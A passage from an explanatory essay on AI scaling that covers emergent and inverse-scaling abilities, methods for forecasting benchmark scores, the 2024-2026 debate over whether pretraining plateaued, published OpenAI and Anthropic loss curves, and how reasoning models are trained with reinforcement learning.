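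The jump came when the model learned which earlier tokens to attend to. A transformer's attention heads determine how much each earlier token influences the next prediction. Before the jump, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly. Afterwards, one kind of head focused on the preceding token and another on the token to copy. When Baherwani and colleagues transplanted the later attention patterns into the version of the model saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the ability.

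The timing varied from run to run. Some of the smallest models never learned the task, all ten runs succeeded at 160 million and 410 million parameters, and larger models learned it earlier on average. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes the same split on other tasks, where runs of the same size did either well or badly depending on the random seed. Researchers who plot one run per size can therefore get either a sudden jump or a smooth line. In these experiments, scale raises the chance that a model learns a skill. Laboratories rarely train the same large model twice, so they usually can't measure this chance.

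The Pythia models are tiny and the tasks are simple, but they show the kind of abrupt learning that a smooth loss curve can hide, since a rarely used skill hardly affects the average loss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all.

An ability may also be less new than it looks. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that claims of emergence assume the model is not relying on memorised data or shortcuts, that simpler models lack the ability, and that nobody could have expected it from the training data. The paper argues that researchers have not conclusively verified any of these assumptions.

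### Tasks on which larger models did worse

Scores can also fall as models grow, a pattern called inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on a public contest to find examples, which drew 99 submissions, 11 of which won prizes. People agreed with the intended answers at least 98% of the time, so the tasks were not trick questions.

The table shows four of the winners. The PaLM column covers models from 1 billion to 540 billion parameters.

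| Task | What the model had to do | PaLM as it grew | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | End "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy", as instructed | Fell, then recovered slightly | Below chance, and worse than every GPT-3 model |
| Modus Tollens | Accept that John has no pet, given that any pet of his would be a dog and he has no dog | Fell, then partly recovered | Nearly perfect |
| Into the Unknown | Pick the new fact that would explain why someone changed a dinner plan | Kept falling | Did well |
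| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern of symbols when told to | Kept falling | Got some right |

McKenzie and colleagues traced larger models' worse results on Memo Trap to the training objective. In ordinary text, "fonder" is by far the most likely word after "Absence makes the heart grow". A better predictor gives it a higher probability, which makes the model less likely to follow an instruction to end the sentence with a different word. Other tasks contained an easier task that resembled the real one. Asked what a beagle is *not* a type of, small models guessed at random, while larger ones could handle the question format but missed the "not" and answered "dog".

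Some of the decline was less worrying than it looked. On the Modus Tollens task, the right answer was always "Yes", so a small model that said yes to everything scored 100%. The larger models that scored near zero were making a mistake that people often make too.

Many of the trends reversed in larger models. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested PaLM on all 11 tasks. The largest PaLM was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. As PaLM got larger, scores fell and then rose on six tasks, improved throughout on one, and kept getting worse on four. When the prompt included one solved example, the trends on those four became flat or U-shaped. However, the largest PaLM often did no better than the smallest, so a reversal did not mean the task was solved.

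Inverse scaling still occurs. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found that larger models did worse than smaller ones on 3.9% to 11.3% of problems, depending on the benchmark, for a total of 115 problems. The reported effect is large, but it would look large regardless, because the calculation covers only problems selected because they showed it. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes tasks built so that longer reasoning lowers a model's accuracy.

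These tasks are a small minority, so they do little to support the claim that scaling achieves nothing. But they are evidence against the assumption that a lower loss makes a model better at everything. They also make forecasting harder, since a trend among small models may reverse in larger ones.

### Can anyone forecast which ability comes next?

The forecasters surprised by Minerva's results in 2022 had relied on judgement and past scores. Since then, researchers have tried to predict individual abilities the way scaling laws predict loss, by fitting a curve to results from small models and extending it to larger ones.

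The results were poor at first. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed existing data and found that a straight line closely fitted the suitably transformed scores only 39% of the time. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental set-up could completely change the trend.

More flexible methods predict accuracy better. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network trained on past scores and token-by-token losses of public models. The network predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve, and it also worked on model families and tasks absent from its training.

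An ability that small models lack altogether is harder to predict, because almost any curve fits a row of zeros. Van Adrichem and colleagues give an example with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. A standard curve fitted to the two smallest models predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would score nearly 100% on AIME, a mathematics competition, but it scored 12%.

Their remedy, which van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) present in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, is to make the test easier in small steps until weak models begin to score. The researchers can show the model the first part of a worked solution, show it the solution with some words hidden, or let a stronger model influence each token it writes. They then fit one formula to all the results:

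accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is the logarithm of the training compute (or of the model's size) and H is the amount of help. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. F is a floor for models that are only guessing, and B and A are the lower and upper ends of the S-curve. The formula adds compute and help inside the curve, so more of one can substitute for more of the other. Testing a small model with plenty of help therefore gives information about how a large model would do with none. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original test.

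Van Adrichem and colleagues tried this on Delphi, a public series of models trained in the same way with different amounts of compute. Using only models trained with up to 10^20 FLOP, they forecast the GSM8K score of a model trained with 1,000 times as much to within 3 percentage points of its true score, 25.9%. A standard curve was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when they included models trained with up to a tenth of the target's compute. Across the model families and tests they studied, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 points without them.

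This is good evidence that some apparently sudden abilities were predictable. But the forecasts require an existing test with worked solutions, and the best Delphi forecasts also needed a stronger model that could do the task when shown the solution. Because results vary randomly between runs, the average error was 3.3 points with several runs at each small scale, but 10.2 with the original single runs. Delphi was also the only one of the five model families designed for this kind of study, and its largest model used about a third of GPT-3's compute.

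Another approach is to track the components an ability depends on. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seeds and studied when they acquired induction, the ability to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. Induction depends on a simpler component that attends to the preceding token. The time at which this component formed almost perfectly predicted the order in which the 30 models would acquire induction, typically with a lead of about 15% of the training run.

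Howe then built an artificial language in which the simpler component was useful on its own. In this language, the component gave a false alarm in all ten runs in which the model was prevented from learning the full ability, and only a rule that combined several signs avoided this. The method therefore requires researchers to know how an ability works inside the model. They know this for induction, but not for abilities such as writing a legal argument.

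Laboratories can now reasonably estimate how a larger model will score on some existing tests before paying to train it. That weakens the old objection that nobody can know what the next increase in scale will bring. But people who hope scaling will lead to AGI also expect abilities for which no test exists, and none of these methods can forecast those. In 2022 Wei and colleagues listed dozens of BIG-Bench tasks on which even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models scored no better than chance, and called them prime candidates for future emergence. They could not predict which abilities would emerge first or how much compute any of them would take.

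## Did scaling stop paying in 2024 and 2025?

A laboratory that can estimate a larger model's scores still has to decide whether the model is worth its price, and reports in late 2024 were discouraging. On 9 November the technology site The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff that Orion matched GPT-4 after only a fifth of its training. Some employees who tested it later, however, found it better at language tasks but not reliably better at coding.

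Four days later Bloomberg reported that Google's next Gemini model was also falling short of the company's hopes, and that Anthropic's planned Claude 3.5 Opus had improved on its predecessor by less than its size and cost seemed to warrant. Both articles relied mostly on unnamed insiders, who judged the models against their companies' expectations. A model can perform as a scaling law predicts and still disappoint people who hoped for an improvement as large as GPT-4's.

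Outsiders could not check much of this. In December the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Anthropic had finished Claude 3.5 Opus, that the model had scaled as it should, and that Anthropic was using it to improve the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied in January 2025 that a larger model had played any part in training 3.5 Sonnet. Altman responded to the reports by posting "there is no wall".

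### Sutskever's two statements

Ilya Sutskever's opinion counted for more than most because he was OpenAI's chief scientist when it built GPT-2 and GPT-3. He left in 2024 to found Safe Superintelligence. That November he told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had levelled off, and in December, at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, he said that pretraining as the field knew it would "unquestionably end".

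Ilya Sutskever argued that compute keeps growing, because chips, algorithms and computing clusters all improve, but data does not, because there is only one internet. He compared its text to a fossil fuel, which people can burn only once. He named agents, synthetic data and more computation when a model answers as possible successors to pre-training. He also showed a chart of brain mass against body mass, on which most mammals lie along one line and humans and their extinct relatives along a steeper one. He took this as a hint that researchers might find something else to scale.

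In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever told Dwarkesh Patel that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research, that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling, and that it was now the age of research again, "just with big computers". He thought companies had liked scaling because it was a low-risk way to spend money, whereas research might produce nothing. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and his main complaint was that models generalise far worse than people.

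Marcus and others took the interview as a concession. A few days later, Sutskever wrote on X that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements without stalling, but that something important would still be missing. This was a claim about AGI, not a report that progress had plateaued. He also had a commercial interest in arguing for an age of research, because his company had raised about $3 billion and could not match its rivals' computing budgets.

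The data argument is serious but incomplete. Developers can repeat text, as the work on multi-epoch training showed, and they can improve the mixture of text or generate more. Sutskever's phrase "as we know it" is compatible with all of these approaches, though each has drawbacks.

### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder with early access, said that each 0.5 increase in the company's version numbers meant roughly ten times the pretraining compute. OpenAI published these scores, in per cent, alongside those of GPT-4o, its standard model, and o3-mini, a small reasoning model.

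| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2 | 62.5 | 15.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 30.7 | 38.0 | 61.0 |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every benchmark in the table, by 7 to 27 points. Its biggest strength was factual knowledge, which fits the view that pretraining supplies knowledge. But o3-mini was well ahead on mathematics and coding, and it was far cheaper. OpenAI charged $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, $10 for GPT-4o and $4.40 for o3-mini. In July 2025 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API.

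The o3-mini column is a poor test of whether scaling pretraining was still worthwhile, because o3-mini had a stage of reasoning training that GPT-4.5 lacked. A fair test would give both base models the same reinforcement learning, but OpenAI published no such comparison. The comparison with GPT-4o is more relevant, and it shows real gains that few customers wanted at 15 times the price. Marcus had predicted roughly this outcome for the next generation of very large models.

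Marcus claimed more than that. On the day of The Information's story, he announced that language models had reached diminishing returns, and in a February 2025 essay he called the failure of pure scaling to produce AGI the "most underreported" story in AI. He was right that pure scaling had not produced AGI, but no other method had either.

The claim about AGI did have wide support. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a large scientific society, published a report with a survey of 475 people, about two thirds of them academics. Of those surveyed, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. Journalists often cited this figure as evidence of a plateau, but someone who expected every larger model to be much better than the last could still have answered "unlikely".

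Other evidence at the time suggested that scaling still helped. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, a week before Sutskever's interview. Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of the Gemini project, credited the model's improvement to better pretraining and post-training, and said he saw no walls. Google published no loss figures to support his account.

### Thirteen base models

Laboratories had always kept their models' losses secret, so for two years the debate relied on benchmark scores and leaks. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's figures, accepting that competitors would learn where the company stood. His chart gives the loss of 13 base models on a fixed set of code from OpenAI's codebase that the company had kept out of training.

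GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news site 机器之心, gives more exact losses for later models, along with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number.

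| Model | Release | Loss on OpenAI's code | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 (reasoning) | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 (reasoning) | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Internal model | Unreleased | 0.732 | No score |

Loss did plateau, and the plateau was flatter than the leaks suggested. From GPT-4 to o3, the loss fell by less than 0.01 in two years. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that even GPT-5.2, almost three years after GPT-4, had a loss only slightly lower, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress until late 2025 came from post-training. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, and GPT-5.5 returned to about GPT-4.5's level.

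Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out the internal model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the first rate, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years, and at the second rate just under one.

The size of the jump depends on how the trend lines are drawn. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on the Swedish news site Techkoll, gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times the earlier rate. Using only GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the best predictors of their day, puts the jump at the bottom of that range. The loss fell by about 0.018 a year between the first two and by about 0.067 a year between the last two. The bend in the trend is sharper partly because OpenAI spent some years selling models smaller than the largest it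 had trained.

GPT-4.5 is the most useful point on the chart for judging the scaling laws. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. From there, the refitted Chinchilla formula predicts that ten times the compute would lower the loss by only about 0.03. OpenAI used ten times the compute for GPT-4.5, and its loss was about 0.034 lower than GPT-4's. The match is partly luck, because the formula's constants come from different text and older training methods. Two years of better data and methods should have lowered the loss by more than the formula predicts. Still, nothing here suggests that more compute had stopped lowering the loss.

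### What a fall of 0.15 means

The newer model's loss is 0.76 per token, 0.15 lower than GPT-4's 0.91. Over 1,000 tokens of code, the difference adds up to 150. Because the loss is a logarithm, the newer model gives the actual text a probability e^150 times as high as GPT-4 does, or about 10^65 times.

The number is less impressive than it looks, because small differences per token multiply into huge ratios over a long text. The newer model's probability for the correct next token is about 16% higher on average (geometric mean), so the 1,000 tokens compress to about 1,096 bits instead of 1,313. For comparison, the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 gives a ratio of e^80.

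An average also doesn't show which tokens improved. The same 0.15 could mean that the newer model predicts every token slightly better, or that it does no better than GPT-4 on 935 of the 1,000 tokens and gives ten times the probability to each of the other 65. In code, most tokens are easy for any good model, and the difficult ones tend to be where the programmer made a decision. A gain concentrated on those tokens would matter much more to someone who wants working programs than an even gain would.

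The lowest loss a model can reach is also unknown. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, reports that Pachocki lists this unknown floor among the weaknesses of the measure, since small reductions close to it might bring large gains in intelligence. OpenAI's chart is compatible with a floor of either 0.6 or 0.3 for this code. If the floor is 0.6, the reducible loss fell from 0.31 to 0.16, nearly half, which would take about 40 times the compute under the refitted Chinchilla exponent. If the floor is 0.3, the reducible loss fell by only a quarter, which would take about five times the compute.

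Pachocki ties specific abilities to levels of loss. In his account, GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, GPT-4 could reason effectively in steps, and models with a loss below 0.8 made a leap in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics. At about 0.76, models solved mathematical problems that had been open for years, including some that OpenAI's own researchers had long thought about.

Two of the 2026 results illustrate his point. An OpenAI model settled the Navier-Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The problem is whether the equations for three-dimensional fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. Techkoll reports that in early December OpenAI announced that a model had also disproved the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, though the proof still needed checking. Roughly, the conjecture is that any smooth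 four-dimensional shape that can be stretched into a sphere can be stretched into one without creasing.

The Navier-Stokes result alone rules out the idea that ability had stopped growing. It is weaker evidence that better pretraining caused the growth, because these models also had far more reinforcement learning than GPT-4 and could reason for much longer. Nobody has published what a base model with a loss of 0.90 would do after the same post-training. People have also drawn the link between loss and ability after the fact. When the chart came out, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about AI, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on it.

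### Did OpenAI fall behind and catch up?

The most mundane explanation of the bend is that OpenAI had trouble with pretraining for two years and then fixed it. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) calls this the null hypothesis and criticises METR for leaving it out of its analysis.

SemiAnalysis wrote in November 2025 that OpenAI had not completed a full-scale pretraining run for a widely deployed new frontier model since GPT-4o in May 2024. That month, The Information described a memo in which Altman praised Google's recent work, particularly in pretraining. It also reported that OpenAI was building a model code-named Shallotpeat to fix problems it had encountered in pretraining. Around March 2026, near the bend in METR's plot, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said a model called Spud brought together the results of two years of research.

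On this account, OpenAI had accumulated ideas and computing capacity that it could not use until its large runs worked. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, so there was time for another run, or for several overlapping runs of increasing scale. The steep fall would then reflect a backlog and be weak evidence of how fast pretraining improves when nothing goes wrong.

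The explanation fits the dates without assuming a new cause, but much of it rests on company statements and industry gossip about what happened inside OpenAI. It also leaves open why the large runs failed. OpenAI may have made avoidable mistakes, or training at that scale may have become harder for everyone. Only the second would be a limit of the method.

### Did AI speed up the research?

The alternative that has drawn the most attention is that AI systems had become good enough to speed up the work of improving AI. METR examined this at Anthropic, with access to confidential evidence. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that abilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the acceleration was probably due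 to AI doing research.

Outsiders cannot examine the basis for that "probably". METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

nostalgebraist, the blogger who had found GPT-3 disappointing, proposed one such interpretation in a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). Progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed in the second half of 2024, but only because OpenAI sped up as it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models began improving about twice as fast only in late 2025, so each company accelerated once. Nobody credited coding agents with the first acceleration, because they were not yet good enough. nostalgebraist suggests that the second may also have come from large-scale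 reinforcement learning.

Neither argument is directly about pretraining. If AI assistance were the main cause of OpenAI's steep fall in loss, Anthropic should show a similarly sharp fall, since its researchers had coding agents at least as good. Its figures, published on 4 December 2026, show at most a mild one. Pachocki says that AI has begun to contribute ideas for pretraining algorithms, but he describes an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining as something that could come as soon as 2027. AI assistance probably helped in 2026, but it is unlikely to account for most of a sevenfold change at one company.

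### Could the curve be an artefact?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase describes this as unlikely but possible, and it could be true in several ways.

OpenAI moved to a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for the change. A larger vocabulary cuts the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each harder to guess, so the loss per token rises even when the model predicts the text equally well. Suppose the new vocabulary cut the code being predicted into 4% fewer tokens. A model exactly as good as GPT-4 would then have a loss of about 0.95 instead of 0.91, a difference larger than GPT-4.5's whole improvement. If the chart doesn't correct for this, it makes GPT-4o and its successors look worse than they were and exaggerates the plateau. The change can't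 explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its vocabulary again.

Ord has also objected that the test text is code. Developers have been training on more and more code, which would lower the loss on code faster than on other writing. Raschka also thinks some recent gains may come from working out how much code to include. Ivanov tested the objection on 19 open-weight models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, using text newer than any of their training data. The relation between loss and ability was much the same on mixtures of code, web pages and miscellaneous text. This supports OpenAI's case, but single datasets agreed with one another less than the mixtures did, and OpenAI's chart uses a single dataset from one company's programmers.

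If OpenAI took its snapshot of the code recently, OpenAI's own models may have written part of it, and newer models trained on similar output would predict it unusually well.

OpenAI admits that the test set is small. This matters less because every model is tested on the same text, so an odd passage affects them all. The difference between 0.904 and 0.902 could still be chance, but a fall of 0.14 across successive models is too large for that.

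Training choices can also change the loss without changing what the finished model can do. According to 机器之心, Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling laws paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, lists three factors that can have this effect: how the learning rate decays at the end of the run, extra training objectives, and evaluation text in a format the model rarely saw. He was explaining how a company might deliberately make its loss look worse, but ordinary changes to the training recipe could also raise or lower the loss by accident.

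These points cast doubt on how high the individual values are, and more doubt on the flat stretch than on the fall. The whole bend could be an artefact only if several of these effects coincided in early 2026.

### Anthropic's curve

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) answered Pachocki by publishing the losses of Anthropic's models. Anthropic measures loss on its own text and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable.

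| Model | Date | Loss on Anthropic's text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

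Anthropic also had a flat stretch, but it was short and covered three mid-sized models in one line. Over the longer span from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, the loss fell by about 0.020 a year. It fell by another 0.013 from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2. That is about 0.031 a year if Fable 5.2 dates from September, as 机器之心 reports, or about 0.022 if it dates from November, when Anthropic announced it, so the acceleration is mild at most. Ending with the internal model instead gives about 0.043 a year, roughly double the rate before April, but that comparison is biased in 2026's favor because the earlier years include no unreleased models.

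METR reads the data similarly. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because OpenAI's loss had been fairly flat while Anthropic's had kept falling.

This is the best available evidence on whether the plateau was general. Anthropic's loss kept falling while critics were saying that pretraining had stopped working. If the supply of text had run out or the method itself had stopped working in 2024, both companies should have stalled for as long as OpenAI did.

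Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said on the same day that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and in many cases much less. If GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute, it took about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, so Anthropic's better models came from smaller runs. Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms. He adds that compute is still perhaps the most important resource, because the experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning behind a model use so much of it.

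Pretraining kept improving, which is evidence against the claim that it had hit a wall. But the improvement came largely from better methods. That fits Marcus's criticism, which was of *pure* scaling.

### Why ability shows no matching break

Kaplan's main caveat is that loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, but their capability scores rose from 127 to 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss usually indicates the least a model can do, but not the most.

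Ability therefore kept rising through the years in which OpenAI's loss stayed flat. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on most of the measures it examined at about the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was WeirdML V2, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Scores there also rose, but a single straight line fit the whole period best. The lack of acceleration may mean that reinforcement learning had not focused on such conditions.

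The puzzle is reversed in 2026, when OpenAI's prediction loss fell several times faster but neither the ECI nor METR's own index, the MCI, began rising faster at the same point. If better prediction brings ability, both indices should have sped up too.

Techkoll reports that METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offered a possible explanation in a note of 5 December. Models differ in how well they predict and in how well they use many output tokens, for instance to work through a problem before answering. Both indices let a model use output tokens flexibly, so improving either ability can raise its score. The balance between the two has shifted over time in OpenAI's models. Gains in the use of output tokens could have raised the scores while loss was flat, and falling loss could have raised them once those gains slowed.

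METR reviews such notes less than its reports, and this one is a hypothesis. It requires one source of progress to fade at about the rate the other grew, which would be a coincidence. If it is right, the bend should show up in tests that allow little or no reasoning before the answer. There is a hint of this in OpenAI's finding, which Kaplan accepts, that its models can do more tasks without written reasoning as the loss falls.

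The indices could also be flawed. Benchmarks saturate as models approach full marks, and Pachocki prefers loss as a measure partly because it doesn't saturate. An index built from tests that nearly all the best models pass would miss a sudden improvement at the top, such as the ability to prove open problems in mathematics.

### What the plateau was

The plateau in OpenAI's loss was mostly specific to OpenAI. The main evidence is that Anthropic's loss fell more steadily, and Vinyals's account of Gemini 3 supports the same conclusion. The plateau was also partly a choice. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that GPT-5 had taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI was getting more for its money from post-training. A company's loss will level off if it stops raising its pretraining compute or cannot get its large runs to work, even if the scaling laws still hold.

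Scaling also reached an economic limit. With the recipes of 2024, a tenfold increase in compute gave GPT-4.5 a loss about as low as the scaling formulas implied and better scores than GPT-4o across the board, but at a price customers would not pay. Marcus and the disappointed insiders were right that the improvement wasn't worth the price at the time. They were wrong to treat this as a property of pretraining, because better recipes could make scaling worthwhile again, and did so within a year.

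Only the laboratories can calculate how much additional compute now lowers loss, because both companies plotted loss against time without showing the compute used for each run. The backlog explanation can be tested without those figures. If it is right, OpenAI's loss will return to roughly its old, slower rate of decline once the company has used up its saved ideas and idle capacity. The unreleased model at 0.732 suggests that this had not happened by November 2026.

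## Are reasoning models another route, or more scaling?

Most of OpenAI's progress while its loss did not improve came from reasoning models. It released the first, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024 and the full o1 that December. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which matched o1. Epoch AI presumed in *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* that R1 had cost a fraction as much to develop. DeepSeek also published R1's weights and training method, so outsiders know far more about it than about o1.

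If reasoning models are a new method, their success suggests that the critics of next-token prediction were right to look for alternatives. But if they are a way to get better results from a pretrained model, they are a reason to keep scaling pretraining.

### How a reasoning model learns

Training starts from a base model and a large set of tasks whose answers a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known result or a software bug with tests that the repaired code must pass. The model writes several attempts at each task, which differ because it chooses tokens partly at random. The program checks each attempt, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. Over thousands of rounds, the model learns to write in ways that tend to produce right answers, such as splitting a problem into parts, checking results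 and starting again after a mistake.

The basic update is a small modification of the one used in pretraining:

change in parameters ∝ sum over attempts of (r − r̄) × ∇ log P(attempt)

Here r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and r̄ is the average of r over attempts at that task. The last factor is the direction in which moving the parameters makes the attempt more probable. Pretraining also moves the parameters to make text more probable, but people wrote that text, and every token gets the same weight. In reinforcement learning the model writes the text, and the weight can be negative.

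Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are right. The average is 0.25, so each right attempt gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. A model that solves a task once in 1,000 attempts has a 0.8% chance of at least one success in eight, while a model that solves it once in ten has a 57% chance. This kind of training therefore works only on tasks that the base model can already solve occasionally.

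A model can learn to reason this way without copying another reasoning model. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a trillion-parameter model pretrained on 30 trillion tokens of text, from which the company tried to remove anything produced by AI. The base model was not trained on reasoning traces, the long chains of steps that reasoning models write. After reinforcement learning, it scored 97.0% on AIME 2025. Its training text included books and academic papers, though, so it probably contained many step-by-step solutions written by people.

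### Why it can spend more compute on each answer

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token it writes, no matter how hard the question is. To work longer on a problem, it has to write more tokens, which it can read back and build on. A base model gains little from this because it drifts off the problem or repeats its mistakes. Reinforcement learning rewards long chains of steps that end in right answers, so the model learns to use them.

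In the October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord estimates that the early reasoning models took only about 1% more training compute than their base models. Reinforcement learning somewhat improved answers of the same length, but most of the gain came from letting models make good use of chains of thought about 30 times as long. A developer pays for training once, but pays for longer answers every time somebody uses the model.

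*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, tests 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on questions they must answer without writing out any reasoning. The results give some idea of how much models depend on written steps. GPT-5.5 correctly answered about half of the questions that take people roughly three minutes. The length of question that models can answer at that success rate, measured by how long people take, has doubled about once a year since 2019, so models were also improving at this well before OpenAI introduced o1.

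### How much faster progress became

Epoch AI's capabilities index (the ECI) puts models and benchmarks on one scale. Each model m has a capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α, so that

score of m on b ≈ σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method, explains that its researchers chose a single scale for simplicity. Epoch fixed the units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

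According to Epoch AI, the best score on this index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, an acceleration of 90%. Growth in METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete half the time, sped up by 40% in October 2024. Epoch's figures from before 2023 are very uncertain, so the earlier rate is less reliable.

The April date is hard to explain by reasoning models, because o1-preview came out five months later. The method may be partly responsible for the early date. A line with one bend can't show a sudden jump, so the fitted bend comes too early. When Epoch AI fitted separate lines for models with and without reasoning training, the best reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and the best of the others by 6.

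In April 2026 Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve by fitting each to earlier models and checking how well it predicted later ones. On three of its four measures of ability, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, with a one-off jump at the arrival of reasoning models and a trend two to three times as steep afterwards. Some smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure. The three measures lean towards mathematics and programming, where programs can check answers and companies have concentrated their reinforcement learning. Progress may not have sped up as much on skills that are harder to check.

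Epoch AI also warns that several things changed within a few months. Companies used more reinforcement learning, and their models began writing out reasoning and using more compute per answer. The trend alone can't show which of these mattered most.

### One speed-up per company

nostalgebraist's observation that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up about twofold, but at different times, helps a little in separating the causes. The rates below use Epoch's index scores for leading models from each company.

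| Company | Period | Index at start | Index at end | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 to May 2024 | GPT-4: 126.2 | GPT-4o: 128.8 | 2 |
| OpenAI | May to December 2024 | GPT-4o: 128.8 | o1: 142.7 | 23 |
| OpenAI | December 2024 to April 2026 | o1: 142.7 | GPT-5.5 Pro: 161.7 | 14 |
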